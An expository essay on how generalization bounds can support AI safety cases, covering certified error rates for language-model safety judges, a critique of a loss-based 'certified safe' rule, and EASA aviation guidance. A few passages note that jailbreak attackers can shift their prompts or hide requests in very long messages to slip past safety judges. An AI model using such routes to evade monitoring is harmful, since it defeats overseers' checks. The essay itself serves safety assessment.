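# Which Goal of Generalization Theory Matters for AI Safety Assurance

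## What safety assurance asks and what generalization theory can offer

Generalization theory studies why a machine-learning model trained on a finite set of examples also works on examples outside that set. Safety assurance is the engineering discipline of justifying, before a system goes into use, the belief that it will never or very rarely do serious harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests a threshold such as no more than one failure in a million demands. The two fields are connected because a neural network's behavior comes from training rather than line-by-line design. Training sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, through many small corrections on examples, so an argument that the network is safe has to rely partly on a claim about what training produces.

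A person deciding whether to release such a system usually needs an answer to one of these questions:

1. Is the failure rate below the limit?
2. Which of these models, or ways of training them, is safer?
3. What will the system do in a situation nobody tested?

Generalization theory has a goal that corresponds to each. For the failure rate, theorists try to derive *certificates*, which are computed upper bounds on a particular model's error rate that hold with a stated probability. For the choice between models, they look for quantities that give a correct *ranking*. For the untested situation, they look for a *causal explanation*, an account of what in the data, architecture or training produces a behavior, and therefore of what would change if that factor changed.

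Theorists have not always kept these goals apart. The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) lists explaining, predicting and improving as separate reasons to want a bound. It notes that a bound used for prediction has to be tight in a high-stakes application, but can be loose if the user only wants to compare networks. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) calls the question of what counts as a good theory "profound and contested". A safety assessor can leave that question open if she knows which of these goals a given result has achieved.

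### The safety case and the threshold

Engineers usually justify a system's safety in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a British defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. At the time, regulators were moving from prescribing designs to setting goals and leaving developers to show how they had met them.

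A safety case contains claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A theorem about generalization could supply the missing step from "few errors in testing" to "few errors in use".

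On 24 June 2026, for example, a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also declare the car's operational design domain, meaning the kinds of road, speed limits, weather, light and traffic in which the car will drive. This domain determines which situations may occur, but not how often each will.

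The same rules contain a risk threshold, a level of expected harm or failure frequency above which a system may not be used. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This requirement gives no number, and Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an illustrative numerical threshold for general-purpose systems, a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. An assessor can compare a certificate directly with a numerical threshold. To apply the human-driver standard, she must first estimate how often competent drivers fail in the same conditions and then compare the system with them, which is closer to ranking than to checking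 against a limit.

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability and severity of harm, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts from the international safety standards. Learning theorists use it to mean a model's expected error. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two by noting that if risk is severity times frequency and the severity is fixed, a limit on risk becomes a limit on how often the system fails. This connection holds only if the theorist and the engineer are counting the same events. But an ordinary error rate counts a harmless misreading of a billboard the same as a missed pedestrian.

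Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why assurance has always required more than a count of failures. In the critical systems that set the state of the art, such as computer-controlled transport, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't support such a claim, so classical assurance combines a bound on failure frequency with a causal explanation, based on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and they recommend surrounding learned components with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means.

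### Risk, samples and the form of a bound

The mathematics starts from a *training distribution* $D$, the source of the training examples. Each example is an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$. The standard assumption is *independent sampling*, which means that every example comes from $D$ and no draw influences another. Ten thousand road photographs nearly satisfy this assumption if each comes from a different trip, but not if they are consecutive frames from one trip. Each consecutive frame nearly repeats the one before, so together they provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent photographs would.

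The *risk* of a model $h$ is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a fresh example from $D$:

$$R_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

Nobody can observe this number directly, but a developer can observe the *sample error* $\hat R_S(h)$, the fraction of wrong answers on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the two numbers. After release, the inputs come from a *deployment distribution*. If this differs from $D$, the difference is called a *distribution shift*.

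Most bounds in the literature have the following shape. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of $S$,

$$R_D(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + C(h, n, \delta).$$

The complexity term $C$ allows for the possibility that the model fits the sample better than it fits the source. It typically grows with the model's flexibility and should shrink as the sample grows. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that results like this inequality have the logical form "if complexity is small, then the gap is small". A large complexity term is therefore not evidence that a model will do badly.

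The probability $1-\delta$ is only over the random draw of the sample. If $\delta = 0.01$ and a developer could repeat the whole procedure many times, each time collecting a fresh sample, training a model and computing the bound, the bound would fall below the true risk in at most about one repetition in a hundred. So $\delta$ accounts for bad luck in sampling, such as a sample that happens to contain too many easy cases. It doesn't account for a sample collected in the wrong place, near-duplicate examples, or a change in what users do after release. $R$, not $\delta$, measures the chance that the model errs on a given input.

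The assumption about sampling matters in the car example too. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a vendor's reading of the companion UN Regulation No. 185, quotes a requirement that manufacturers explain how they select test scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the operating domain and its boundaries. Choosing scenarios for coverage is sensible engineering, but they are then not random draws from the traffic the car will meet. The fraction the car fails is therefore not a sample error in the sense above, and the inequality does not apply to it without further work.

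The simplest certificate is a *held-out bound*, which uses $m$ examples that played no part in training. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the extra term as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 held-out examples and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.015, so a model that errs on 2% of them has a certified risk of about 3.5%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* accepts that such a bound is about as tight as possible but calls it worthless as an explanation, because it only says that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. The thesis proposes that an explanation of a model's success should use no more information than the training procedure had.

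An assessor has no reason to follow that rule. If she only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, a held-out certificate is enough for the distribution it came from, even though it offers no insight. But it requires correctly labeled examples, which are expensive and which developers would rather use for training. It also applies to only one model. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) observe in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that the computation depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data distribution, so a developer who retrains or fine-tunes the model has to repeat it.

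### Right about one thing, useless for another

Suppose a company has two filters, A and B, that should block messages asking a chatbot for help with making poisons. On the training distribution, A misclassifies 2% of messages and B misclassifies 4%, though nobody at the company knows these figures. The company uses a generalization bound that penalizes network size. Because A is a much larger network, the bound certifies an error rate of at most 30% for A and 10% for B. Both certificates are correct, but an engineer who uses them to rank the filters will pick B, which has the higher error rate.

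A colleague instead scores each filter by how little its verdicts change when she slightly perturbs its parameters. This score correctly ranks A ahead, but it isn't an estimate of error rate. A could have come out ahead by the same margin if the filters' error rates had been 20% and 40%, so she can't use the score to check whether either filter meets a limit of 5%.

Another engineer works out how the filters operate. In the training data, nearly every dangerous message named a chemical, and both networks learned to block messages that name one. He is right, and his explanation lets him predict that a message describing the chemical without naming it will get through. No one could have predicted this from the certificates or the score. The explanation also suggests a remedy, adding such messages to the training data. But he can't give a failure rate, because that depends on how many users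 write this way.

Say that after release 40% of incoming messages are of this kind, and that filter A lets them all through. Its error rate in use is then at least 40%. The 30% certificate remains true of the distribution it referred to. A tighter one would not have helped, as a little algebra makes plain. Let $\rho$ be the share of deployment inputs that are of a kind absent, or nearly absent, from the training distribution. Then

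$$R_{\text{deployment}}(h) = (1-\rho)\,R_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \rho\,R_{\text{novel}}(h).$$

Evidence from the training distribution constrains only the familiar part. The novel part can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, however precisely the training risk is known. Many different models can also fit the training distribution equally well but disagree on novel inputs, which is called underspecification. To say anything about $R_{\text{novel}}$, an assessor needs either data from the new situation or a causal explanation for expecting a particular behavior there.

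The invented filters have real counterparts in the literature. Dziugaite and colleagues cite earlier findings that some state-of-the-art bounds grow as the training set grows, while the actual gap shrinks. A developer who used such a bound to choose between two models could end up preferring the one trained on less data.

They also give an example of a valid bound that depends on a quantity that doesn't cause good performance. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The computer stores the boundary as a list of weights $w$, and only the direction of $w$ affects the predictions. Yet a bound proportional to the length of $w$ is correct, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If $w$ is shrunk to a hundredth of its length after training, the predictions and the true error stay the same,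 but the formula gives a value a hundred times smaller, which may well be false. The bound held only because the training procedure tied the length of $w$ to the width of the margin. Rescaling the weights would therefore not improve the classifier, even though it changes the value the formula gives.

Measures used to rank models have done worse in experiments than this might suggest. Researchers usually score them with a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A perfect order scores 1 and a reversed one −1. An influential study by Jiang and colleagues averaged such scores over many experimental settings, but Dziugaite and colleagues objected that an average can hide complete failure in a particular setting. They trained thousands of networks on two standard image collections, varying the width,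 depth, learning rate and amount of training data. They then tested whether each of 24 candidate measures correctly predicted which of two networks had the larger gap, across more than 1.6 million pairs. For every measure, they found some change to the training set-up under which its predictions were always wrong.

The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives a more favorable account of this line of research, describing measures based on flatness (roughly, how little a network's error rises when its weights move) as highly predictive across a range of settings. The two descriptions are compatible, since a measure can do well over most of a range and fail completely at one point in it. A researcher looking for promising ideas can work with the average. But a developer who is about to change one particular thing, such as the network's depth, needs the measure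 to work for that change, and a good average is weak evidence that it will. This objection to averaging also applies to today's language models, although the figures themselves come from small image classifiers and don't transfer.

### Random labels and the trouble with classical bounds

This is pressing because classical theory gives large complexity terms for modern networks. In its simplest form, the term is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. Once $p$ reaches $n$, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it allows a gap of 100%, the largest possible. Successful image-recognition networks often had millions more parameters than training examples, and the larger ones tended to generalize better.

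*Explaining generalization in deep learning* recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues which showed that the problem was more fundamental than loose arithmetic. They started with a network that reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and also did well on new photographs. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again by the same method. It still reached zero training error, but it did no better than guessing on new photographs, because the random labels contained no pattern to learn.

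Some bounds have a complexity term that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. In the random-label run, the sample error is 0 and the true risk is 90%, the error rate for guessing among ten classes, so this term must be at least 90% for such a bound to hold. The term is the same when the labels are real, and the sample error is again 0, so the bound for the properly trained network is also at least 90%, however good that network is.

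The solution is to let the theory use facts about the data or the training procedure. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) requires any acceptable theory to explain both runs, the memorizing one and the learning one, with a single account. It named a tight guarantee for problems of practical interest as the ultimate goal, but judged that goal out of reach at the time. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proved that, for networks with more parameters than examples, no bound that ignores both the data distribution and the training algorithm can be tight for every combination of the two. PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalize a model for how far it departs from a choice fixed before anyone saw the data, are one way around this limit, and held-out bounds avoid it altogether.

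Much of the field has since changed its aim. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a move away from end-to-end guarantees, which suited simple learning systems, and toward a "mechanics" of learning that would describe, explain and eventually predict what training does. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the field should conduct its research, argues that the new work often relies on stylized models and limiting cases far from the systems that companies deploy, and recommends treating any such theory as partial. The change is still welcome to someone who is worried about an untested situation and lacks an explanation of what training does. It helps less with checking a failure limit, which still depends mainly on held-out data. A limit of one failure in a million requires a great deal of that data.

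## Certified error rates for language-model safety judges

Many companies use a second language model to check their chatbot's answers. This *judge* reads the user's message and the chatbot's answer, and labels the exchange safe or unsafe. The company's software can then block the answer or pass it to a person. An assessor will want to know how often the judge is wrong. She could use a held-out bound, but that takes labeled examples away from training. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) avoid this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* by computing a certificate from the same examples on which they trained the judge.

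### How certificates reached language models

These certificates are PAC-Bayes bounds. Before seeing any data, the theorist chooses a *prior*, which spreads a total weight of one over all the models that training could produce. The penalty in the bound is small if training ends at a model that the prior weighted heavily. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this idea to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for small neural networks. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and others obtained much tighter bounds for image classifiers by compressing the trained networks. Their prior favored models with short descriptions, so a network that fits into few bits has a small penalty.

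Extending this to language models raised three problems, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve:

- The words in a document depend on one another, so they are not independent draws. The researchers counted each document as one example instead.
- The usual error measure for a language model is its *next-token loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that actually came next. This loss has no upper limit, and the bound needs one. They mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of random guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Every probability is then at least $\alpha/V$, which limits the loss.
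- Language models have far more parameters than image classifiers. The researchers trained theirs in a heavily restricted form, SubLoRA, which takes very few bits to store.

They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters. Here "non-vacuous" only means better than guessing the next token at random, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess is wrong 99.998% of the time. The bound also covers only the compressed model, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that such severe compression makes a language model substantially worse. A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counted single tokens rather than documents as data points, which gave many more data points from the same text.

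These language-model bounds concern how well a model predicts text. Lamb and colleagues instead bound how often a judge's label is wrong, which is much closer to what an assessor asks.

### From an adaptor to a number of bits

Lamb and colleagues start with a guardrail model, a language model that its developer has already trained to recognize unsafe content, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They freeze its weights and train a small add-on, an *adaptor*, on labeled exchanges. The standard adaptor, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and can contain millions of trained numbers. Their version, LoRA-GT, has far fewer. The smallest has 32, one per layer of the network, and each controls the size of a fixed, randomly chosen change to that layer's weights.

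The next step is *quantization*, which rounds the trained numbers to a few allowed values. In this example, each number becomes −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. The 32 values take two bits each and the scale takes 16, so the adaptor occupies 80 bits. An earlier design kept a separate scale for every layer, which took 512 bits and brought the total to 576.

The researchers then run a standard lossless compression program on the file and keep whichever version is shorter. A decoder also has to know where the file ends, so they encode its length too. For an 80-bit file this costs 11 more bits, bringing the total to 91. (Their actual files are slightly longer, because they also record a random seed and the settings the researchers chose.)

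The guardrail's 8 billion weights add nothing to this count, which is valid as long as they do not depend on the sample used for the certificate. The penalty only has to cover what the adaptor learned from that sample, so the method works much better here than for a language model trained from scratch.

### From bits to an error rate

A simple case shows why a short description helps. Suppose an adaptor has a true error rate of $p$. The probability that it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. But training searches through many adaptors, and if there are enough candidates, a bad one may look perfect by luck. At most $2^{91}$ adaptors have descriptions of 91 bits or fewer. The probability that any of them has an error rate above $p$ and still makes no mistakes is therefore at most $2^{91}(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives

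$$p = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{91\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The term $91 \ln 2$, about 63, is the same description length in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. With 792 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a certified error rate of 8.0%.

Real judges make mistakes on their training data, so Lamb and colleagues use a more general bound. They write it in a form due to Catoni, which they show is equivalent to the following. For a description of $L$ bits, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

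$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(h)\,\big\|\,R(h)\big) \;\le\; \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how surprising an observed error rate $q$ would be if the true rate were $p$. The certificate is the largest true rate that satisfies the inequality. For an error-free judge and 792 examples, the certificate is 8.4%, slightly more than the simple formula gives.

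A held-out bound doesn't have to account for the search over possible judges, because the developer chose the judge before anyone looked at the held-out examples. The numerator therefore falls from about 70 to $\ln(1/\delta)$, which is about 3. The table compares the two bounds for the smallest and largest samples in the study, with an 80-bit adaptor and $\delta = 0.05$. It includes rows for a 16% error rate because real judges err at about that rate.

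| Examples | Errors on them | Certificate from training data | Certificate from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 | none | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| 792 | 16% | 35% | 19% |
| 300,567 | none | 0.024% | 0.001% |
| 300,567 | 16% | 16.8% | 16.2% |

For an error-free judge, the certificate from training data is more than twenty times looser at either sample size. With 300,567 examples and a realistic error rate, the two certificates are nearly equal because the penalty is small compared with the error rate. Lowering the certified rate much further would then require a better judge, since a better bound would hardly help.

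(The Hoeffding formula from the previous section would give 4.3% rather than 0.4% for 792 error-free held-out examples. It is simpler, but it makes no use of the fact that error rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.)

### The case for not holding data out

The comparison in the table is a little unfair to Lamb and colleagues because the held-out column assumes a second set of labeled examples. A developer with only 792 examples in total can't train on the ones she holds out. Lamb and colleagues make this practical argument, and they tested it by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When they held out very little, their certificates were tighter than the held-out bound, by as much as 27 percentage points on the smallest benchmark. But the held-out bound became tighter once they held out about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks, or about 1% on a benchmark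 of 28,984 examples. On the largest benchmark, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

Ten percent of 792 is 79 examples. The paper calls this a substantial share, but I expect few developers would miss 79 examples when training an adaptor with 32 adjustable numbers. Avoiding a held-out set matters more if labels are so scarce that even 79 is too many to set aside, or if the developer can't be sure that her held-out examples are separate from the training data.

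The paper's other argument is the familiar one that a held-out bound explains nothing, because it gives the same result for a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor with equal held-out error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept a looser bound in exchange for an explanation even more openly. They bound a language model's next-token loss by counting the internal features active across a dataset, and concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the frozen model would be tighter but would provide "no structural insight".

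An assessor checking a failure limit doesn't need that insight, and the judge certificates may not provide much of it. Lamb and colleagues report that tighter certificates are associated much more strongly with shorter descriptions than with the size of the guardrail model. This is mostly to be expected, because the certificate formula includes description length but not guardrail size. Evidence that simplicity causes good generalization would have to come from the judges' errors on new examples, where the study found something different.

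### The tightest certificate and the better judge

The researchers adapted five judges: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They used four public benchmarks of labeled content: Egida (792 training examples), OpenAI Moderation (1,344), Aegis 2.0 (28,984) and BeaverTails (300,567). For each judge and benchmark, they certified both the error rate and the Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability of harm and the correct label (0 or 1). The Brier risk matters when a company blocks an answer only if that probability exceeds some threshold. In all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and measure, LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate and standard LoRA's was vacuous.

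The results on BeaverTails show what the tighter certificate cost:

| Judge | Test errors, standard LoRA | Test errors, compact LoRA-GT | Certificate, compact LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14.6% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 14.6% | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.1% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

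The certified error rate with standard LoRA was 100% for all five judges. Switching to the compact adaptor lowered it to between 16.9% and 22.6%, but raised the actual error rate on new examples by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. A developer who chose between the two adaptors by certified error rate would pick the less accurate judge in all five cases. The same holds for error rates on the other three benchmarks.

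The reporting favors standard LoRA in one way. All of its certificates were vacuous, so the researchers showed the LoRA version with the lowest test error, which is partly a matter of luck. Luck could explain some of the difference on Egida, which has only 196 test examples, but not much of it on BeaverTails, which has 33,396.

The standard adaptor gets such a bad certificate because it takes so many bits to describe. One of the LoRA adaptors for the smaller Llama Guard takes about 1.97 million bits, or 1.37 million nats, which is about 4.6 nats for each of the 300,567 examples. Even if the judge had made no training errors, the bound would be 98.9%. The bound is this high because the developer could have ended up with so many different adaptors, and it has almost nothing to do with how well this one works.

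Although this method cannot certify the standard adaptor, an assessor can do so with an ordinary held-out bound, because the 33,396 test examples played no part in training. For Qwen3Guard 8B with standard LoRA, the held-out bound gives a certified error rate of about 14.7%, including a correction for picking the best of six versions. That is lower than the compact adaptor's certified rate of 16.9%, and the standard adaptor is also the better judge.

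Choosing a model by its certificate raises test error less when all the candidates are compact. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the researchers chose among nine versions of LoRA-GT, first by certificate and then by error on a held-out tenth of the data. Choosing by certificate gave them the version with the lowest test error on two of the four benchmarks. Average test error was 21.7% with this method and 20.9% with held-out error. Most of the difference comes from Egida, where the gap is about seven test examples.

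The best degree of compression also depends on the amount of data. Storing each of the 32 numbers in four bits instead of two adds 64 bits, or about 44 nats. This loosens the certificate noticeably when spread over 792 examples but hardly at all over 300,567, where the errors caused by coarser rounding do more harm. In the experiments, two bits gave the tightest certificates on average for the two small benchmarks, and four bits did for the two large ones.

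### What the certificate assumes

The certificate applies to one distribution of exchanges. Lamb and colleagues state that this distribution depends on the chatbot's weights, its sampling method, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and the prompts users send. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies. The responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small model released in 2023, so a BeaverTails certificate applies only to judging Alpaca-7B's answers, not those of a current chatbot. The Egida responses came from a mixture of ten models, and Lamb and colleagues note that a certificate for the mixture doesn't carry over even to one of the ten.

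The prompts may include attacks. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But the certificates hold only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the sample, and attackers who notice which prompts get past the judge will send more of them, which changes the distribution. The researchers also dropped very long prompts and responses from Egida and Aegis, so those certificates don't cover an attacker who hides a request in a very long message.

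When the chatbot changes, a developer can recompute the PAC-Bayes certificate with one pass over a labeled sample from the new distribution, but this removes the main reason for using the method. If she keeps the old judge, the new sample is held-out data because it played no part in training. She can therefore use the tighter held-out bound, which doesn't depend on the adaptor's bits. The PAC-Bayes certificate has an advantage only if she also trains the judge on the new examples.

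The theory also assumes that every label is correct, but in practice each label is a human judgment. For Egida, it is the majority vote of five annotators. If a share $\eta$ of the labels in the distribution is wrong, the judge's true error rate can exceed the certified one by up to $\eta$. If the annotators all overlooked the same subtle kind of harm, the judge would learn to overlook it too, and the certified error rate would not include those mistakes.

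The certification examples must also be absent from the guardrail model's own training data, because otherwise its 8 billion weights would depend on them. The authors say they are not aware of any overlap. An assessor would want firmer evidence, especially for public benchmarks.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the certified error rate combines two very different mistakes: blocking a harmless answer and letting a harmful one through. Let $\pi$ be the share of exchanges that are unsafe. Then

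$$\Pr[\text{judge says safe} \mid \text{exchange is unsafe}] \;\le\; \frac{R(h)}{\pi}.$$

A judge with a certified error rate of 16.9% could miss about a third of unsafe exchanges if half of all exchanges are unsafe, and every unsafe exchange if only 5% are. An assessor who cares about missed harm should ask for a certificate computed from unsafe exchanges alone. The same formula works, but it needs enough unsafe examples, which are usually the hardest to collect.

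### Does a bound below 1 make a model safe?

The certificates above at least concern a judge's mistakes about safety. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), instead proposes a deployment rule based on next-token loss. Under this rule, a developer computes a PAC-Bayes bound for a language model adapted with LoRA. If the bound is below 1, the adaptation is "certified safe". Otherwise, the developer should use a smaller adaptor or more data.

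Guo divides the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 nats in the thesis, so a bound of 1 corresponds to guessing the next token at random and has no connection with safety. For versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Guo reports bounds of 0.918, 0.873 and 0.822. Even the lowest of these allows a loss of 8.9 nats per token. A model that chose at random among about 7,200 tokens at every step would have the same loss, so the rule would certify a model that produces gibberish.

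The verdict also depends on whether tokens or documents count as the data points. The three bounds above use tokens. When Guo uses documents instead, the bounds for the same three models are 1.148, 1.117 and 1.071, and none of them passes.

The numbers also have problems. The thesis reports a training loss of 0.847 for the smallest model, which would be 9.1 nats per token, far higher than a working language model should have. Either the adapted model was very poor or the table uses some other scale. In a running example, a bank adapts a model to 2,000 regulatory documents, and Guo gives the penalty as roughly $\sqrt{r(d+k)/N} \approx 0.18$, with $r = 16$, $d+k = 8192$ and $N = 2000$. Those values give about 8. The full formula also counts the 64 matrices that LoRA adapts, which raises the result to about 65. Without the factors that the notation leaves out, the rule would reject the model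 it is supposed to approve. Those factors could be small, but the thesis doesn't show that they are small enough to make up the difference.

Guo's note on limitations is more careful than the rule. Guo writes there that the bound is useful only when it is below 1, and that it doesn't show that every adapted model generalizes. I think this is the right reading. A bound below 1 gives some information about the model's loss, but it doesn't show whether that loss is acceptable or has anything to do with harm.

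### What next-token loss can say about harm

A low next-token loss means that a model predicts a certain kind of text well. If that text consists of working instructions for making poisons, a model with a low loss is dangerous, and a tighter certificate makes this more certain. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model could behave terribly in one document out of ten thousand with almost no effect on the loss.

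There is still a connection, and it is possible to work out how strong it is. Suppose a language model writes documents like those in its training distribution. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount, in nats per document, by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest loss that any model could achieve. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\Pr[\text{model's document is harmful}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{real document is harmful}] + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

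So if the training text is harmless and the model imitates it almost perfectly, the model's own text will be mostly harmless too. But the imitation must be extremely close. Once $\varepsilon$ is 2 nats, the last term reaches 1 and the inequality becomes useless. For a 500-token document, that is 0.004 nats per token, whereas Guo's best certificate allows a total loss of 8.9. To limit the extra probability of harm to one percentage point, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 0.0002 nats for the whole document. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for human text anywhere near that precisely, so an assessor couldn't check this condition even with a perfect bound on the model's loss.

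The inequality also doesn't cover prompts that a user deliberately makes unlike anything in the training text. For claims about harm, an assessor does better to define a harmful outcome, have people label examples of it, and bound how often it occurs. Lamb and colleagues do this for judges, and the same approach works for the chatbot's own answers. The remaining difficulty is that their best certified error rate is about 17%, while many safety limits are thousands or millions of times lower.

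## Showing that a failure is rare enough

Civil aviation has some of the lowest limits on failure rates of any industry. For failures that could destroy a large airliner, the usual target is fewer than one per billion flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the European Union, has asked developers of machine-learning systems for generalization bounds. Its experience is a good test of whether a certificate can support a claim about very rare failures.

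### What EASA asks of a neural network

EASA began with a joint project that ran from July 2019 to March 2020. It worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, on a neural network for visual landing guidance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) recounts that project and reports on its successor, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and focused on a network that spots other aircraft. The first project examined whether neural networks could have performance guarantees and proposed a W-shaped development process. Aircraft engineers traditionally follow a V, working down from requirements to an implementation and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and testing the result.

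The second project added two conditions that any guarantee depends on. The network has to perform as well on the aircraft's hardware as it did on the computers used to train it, and the system has to check, while running, that its inputs fit the distribution identified during development. Cima and colleagues call this check "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

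The check is needed because, as the algebra in the first section shows, the failure rate on novel inputs could be anything. Suppose that one image in a thousand is novel, and that a monitor catches 99% of these and hands control to the pilot. The monitor then misses a novel image once in every 100,000 images, and nothing limits how badly the network may respond to it. An applicant who needs a failure rate of one in a million must find a better monitor or some other argument about the missed images, however tight the network's certificate is.

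In March 2024, in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, EASA turned this work into numbered objectives. Objective LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The guidance that follows starts with a classical bound based on the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For $n$ training examples, it limits the generalization gap to

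$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a family with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, bounding the gap at one percentage point would take about 124 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data" and hopes that applicants will soon have tighter ones. Until then, it points them to held-out bounds, which require a large test set in addition to the training data.

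This fallback complicates another objective, LM-14, which requires the applicant to verify the bounds from LM-04 on the test data. That makes sense for a bound computed from training data, because the test set can show whether the prediction was right. If the bound came from the test set, checking it against the same examples would be circular, and the applicant would need a second test set to verify it. In safety-related applications, EASA requires that test sets share no data point with the training or validation data. It also warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, so that the applicant has to collect a new one.

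The Concept Paper describes the generalization gap as the difference between the performance observed in development and what an applicant can guarantee in operation. The formula supports this description only if the aircraft's inputs come from the same distribution as the data. Other objectives have to cover cases where they don't, including requirements on how well the data represent the operating conditions and separate tests with out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. An assessor should read LM-04 together with those objectives, since a bound alone would satisfy its wording but would not cover weather missing from the data.

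### What the regulator's own research found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed it in May 2024. They tried several generalization bounds, first on miniature models and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air-traffic control instructions, finding damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

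In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report that some bounds gave precise limits on the generalization gap for moderately sized networks, but the bounds computed for deep neural networks were inconclusive. They also warn applicants against misreading bounds, because some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization.

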